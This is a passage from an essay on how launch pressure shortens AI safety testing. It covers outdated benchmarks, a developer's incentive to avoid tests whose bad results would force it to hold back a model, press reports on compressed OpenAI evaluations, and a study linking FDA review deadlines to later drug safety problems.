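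Tests also stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, and replacing them is slow. AISI took five months to build its hardest simulated network. If a developer released a model every ten weeks and began building such a test only when it noticed the old one was no longer useful, it would release two more models before the new test was ready. In the meantime, its staff could run the old tests quickly but would learn very little from them. Testing can therefore be short because the developer has no tests worth spending more time on.

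### The advantage of not knowing

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define "deliberate ignorance" as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. An AI developer can rationally make this choice when a bad test result would oblige it to act.

Under the value-of-information formula, no test has a negative value, because a developer can ignore the result. A test can have a negative value for the developer if a law or a public promise requires it to hold the model back after a bad result. Suppose that, for the late test in the worked example, the developer bears only a quarter of any harm and the public bears the rest.

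| Expected loss per model | Developer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Late test, with a duty to hold after a bad result | 1.95 | 2.92 |

The test benefits society but nearly doubles the developer's losses. Unless the developer bears more than 60% of the harm, it is better off not testing. Without refusing outright, the developer can choose an easy test, put little work into elicitation, or schedule the test for after the decision. It can easily explain any of these as a shortage of time.

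The rule can remove this incentive by treating an untested model as dangerous. A developer that ran no test would then have to hold the model back, and the developer's loss would be 12.25 instead of 1.95. Anthropic followed a milder version of this principle with Claude Opus 4.

Nobody has published evidence that an AI company skipped a test to avoid the answer, and it would be very hard to tell such a case from ordinary haste. The filing that Rijo quotes is a small piece of evidence on the other side. In it, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Securities law gives a company selling shares a strong reason to disclose such an estimate, and a private company would have had less reason to write it down.

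### Reports from inside OpenAI

The most detailed report of shortened testing is Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups recently had only days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

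OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The sources were anonymous, and "less than a week" wasn't true of everyone, since METR had o3 for about three weeks by its own count. But METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5 two months earlier, which fits the general account. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for existing tests, which software can run overnight, but it doesn't address GPT-4, where people needed two months to find dangers that no test yet covered.

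An earlier Washington Post report, from July 2024, described similar pressure before the launch of GPT-4o that May. Employees said OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

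OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on October 9, 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

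Both sides could be describing the same conversations, and the public record doesn't show whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. OpenAI gave METR a team inside the company the following month, which doesn't fit well with a wish to keep METR out altogether, although OpenAI set the terms. The dispute matters for timing, though it doesn't show that any test was late or short. An early warning often starts with an employee telling an outsider or a manager about a result that nobody has finished checking. If employees think they could lose their jobs for this, they will wait until they are certain.

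### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best measurement of how deadlines affect safety decisions comes from medicine, as there is no comparable study of AI models. Since 1992, American law has set target dates for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to finish reviewing new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether reviewers made worse decisions when these dates were close.

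They looked at new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005 and found that, once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
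| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 1% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 5% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be modest or very large. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal later that year. In a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines, and suggested that the deadlines may have disrupted the last stage of deliberation.

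The comparison doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, because difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be more likely to remain undecided as the deadline approaches. It also doesn't show that short reviews are dangerous in themselves, since many drugs in the comparison group were approved after shorter reviews, well before their deadlines. If the effect is real, the problems come from having to finish a review by a fixed date.

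AI developers face that situation whenever a launch date is set before the tests are done, and in some ways theirs is worse. The FDA is independent of the drug's maker and loses no revenue if it refuses approval, while an AI developer judges its own product. The FDA also reviews trials that have already finished, whereas AI testers may still be running theirs in the last week before launch. But an AI developer can move its own launch date, while FDA reviewers could not move a target set by law. The developer can also restrict or update a faulty model within hours, as long as it controls the servers. The study is a good reason to distrust a favourable result that arrives just before a launch, but it can't be used to calculate how much more often AI models released that way will cause harm.
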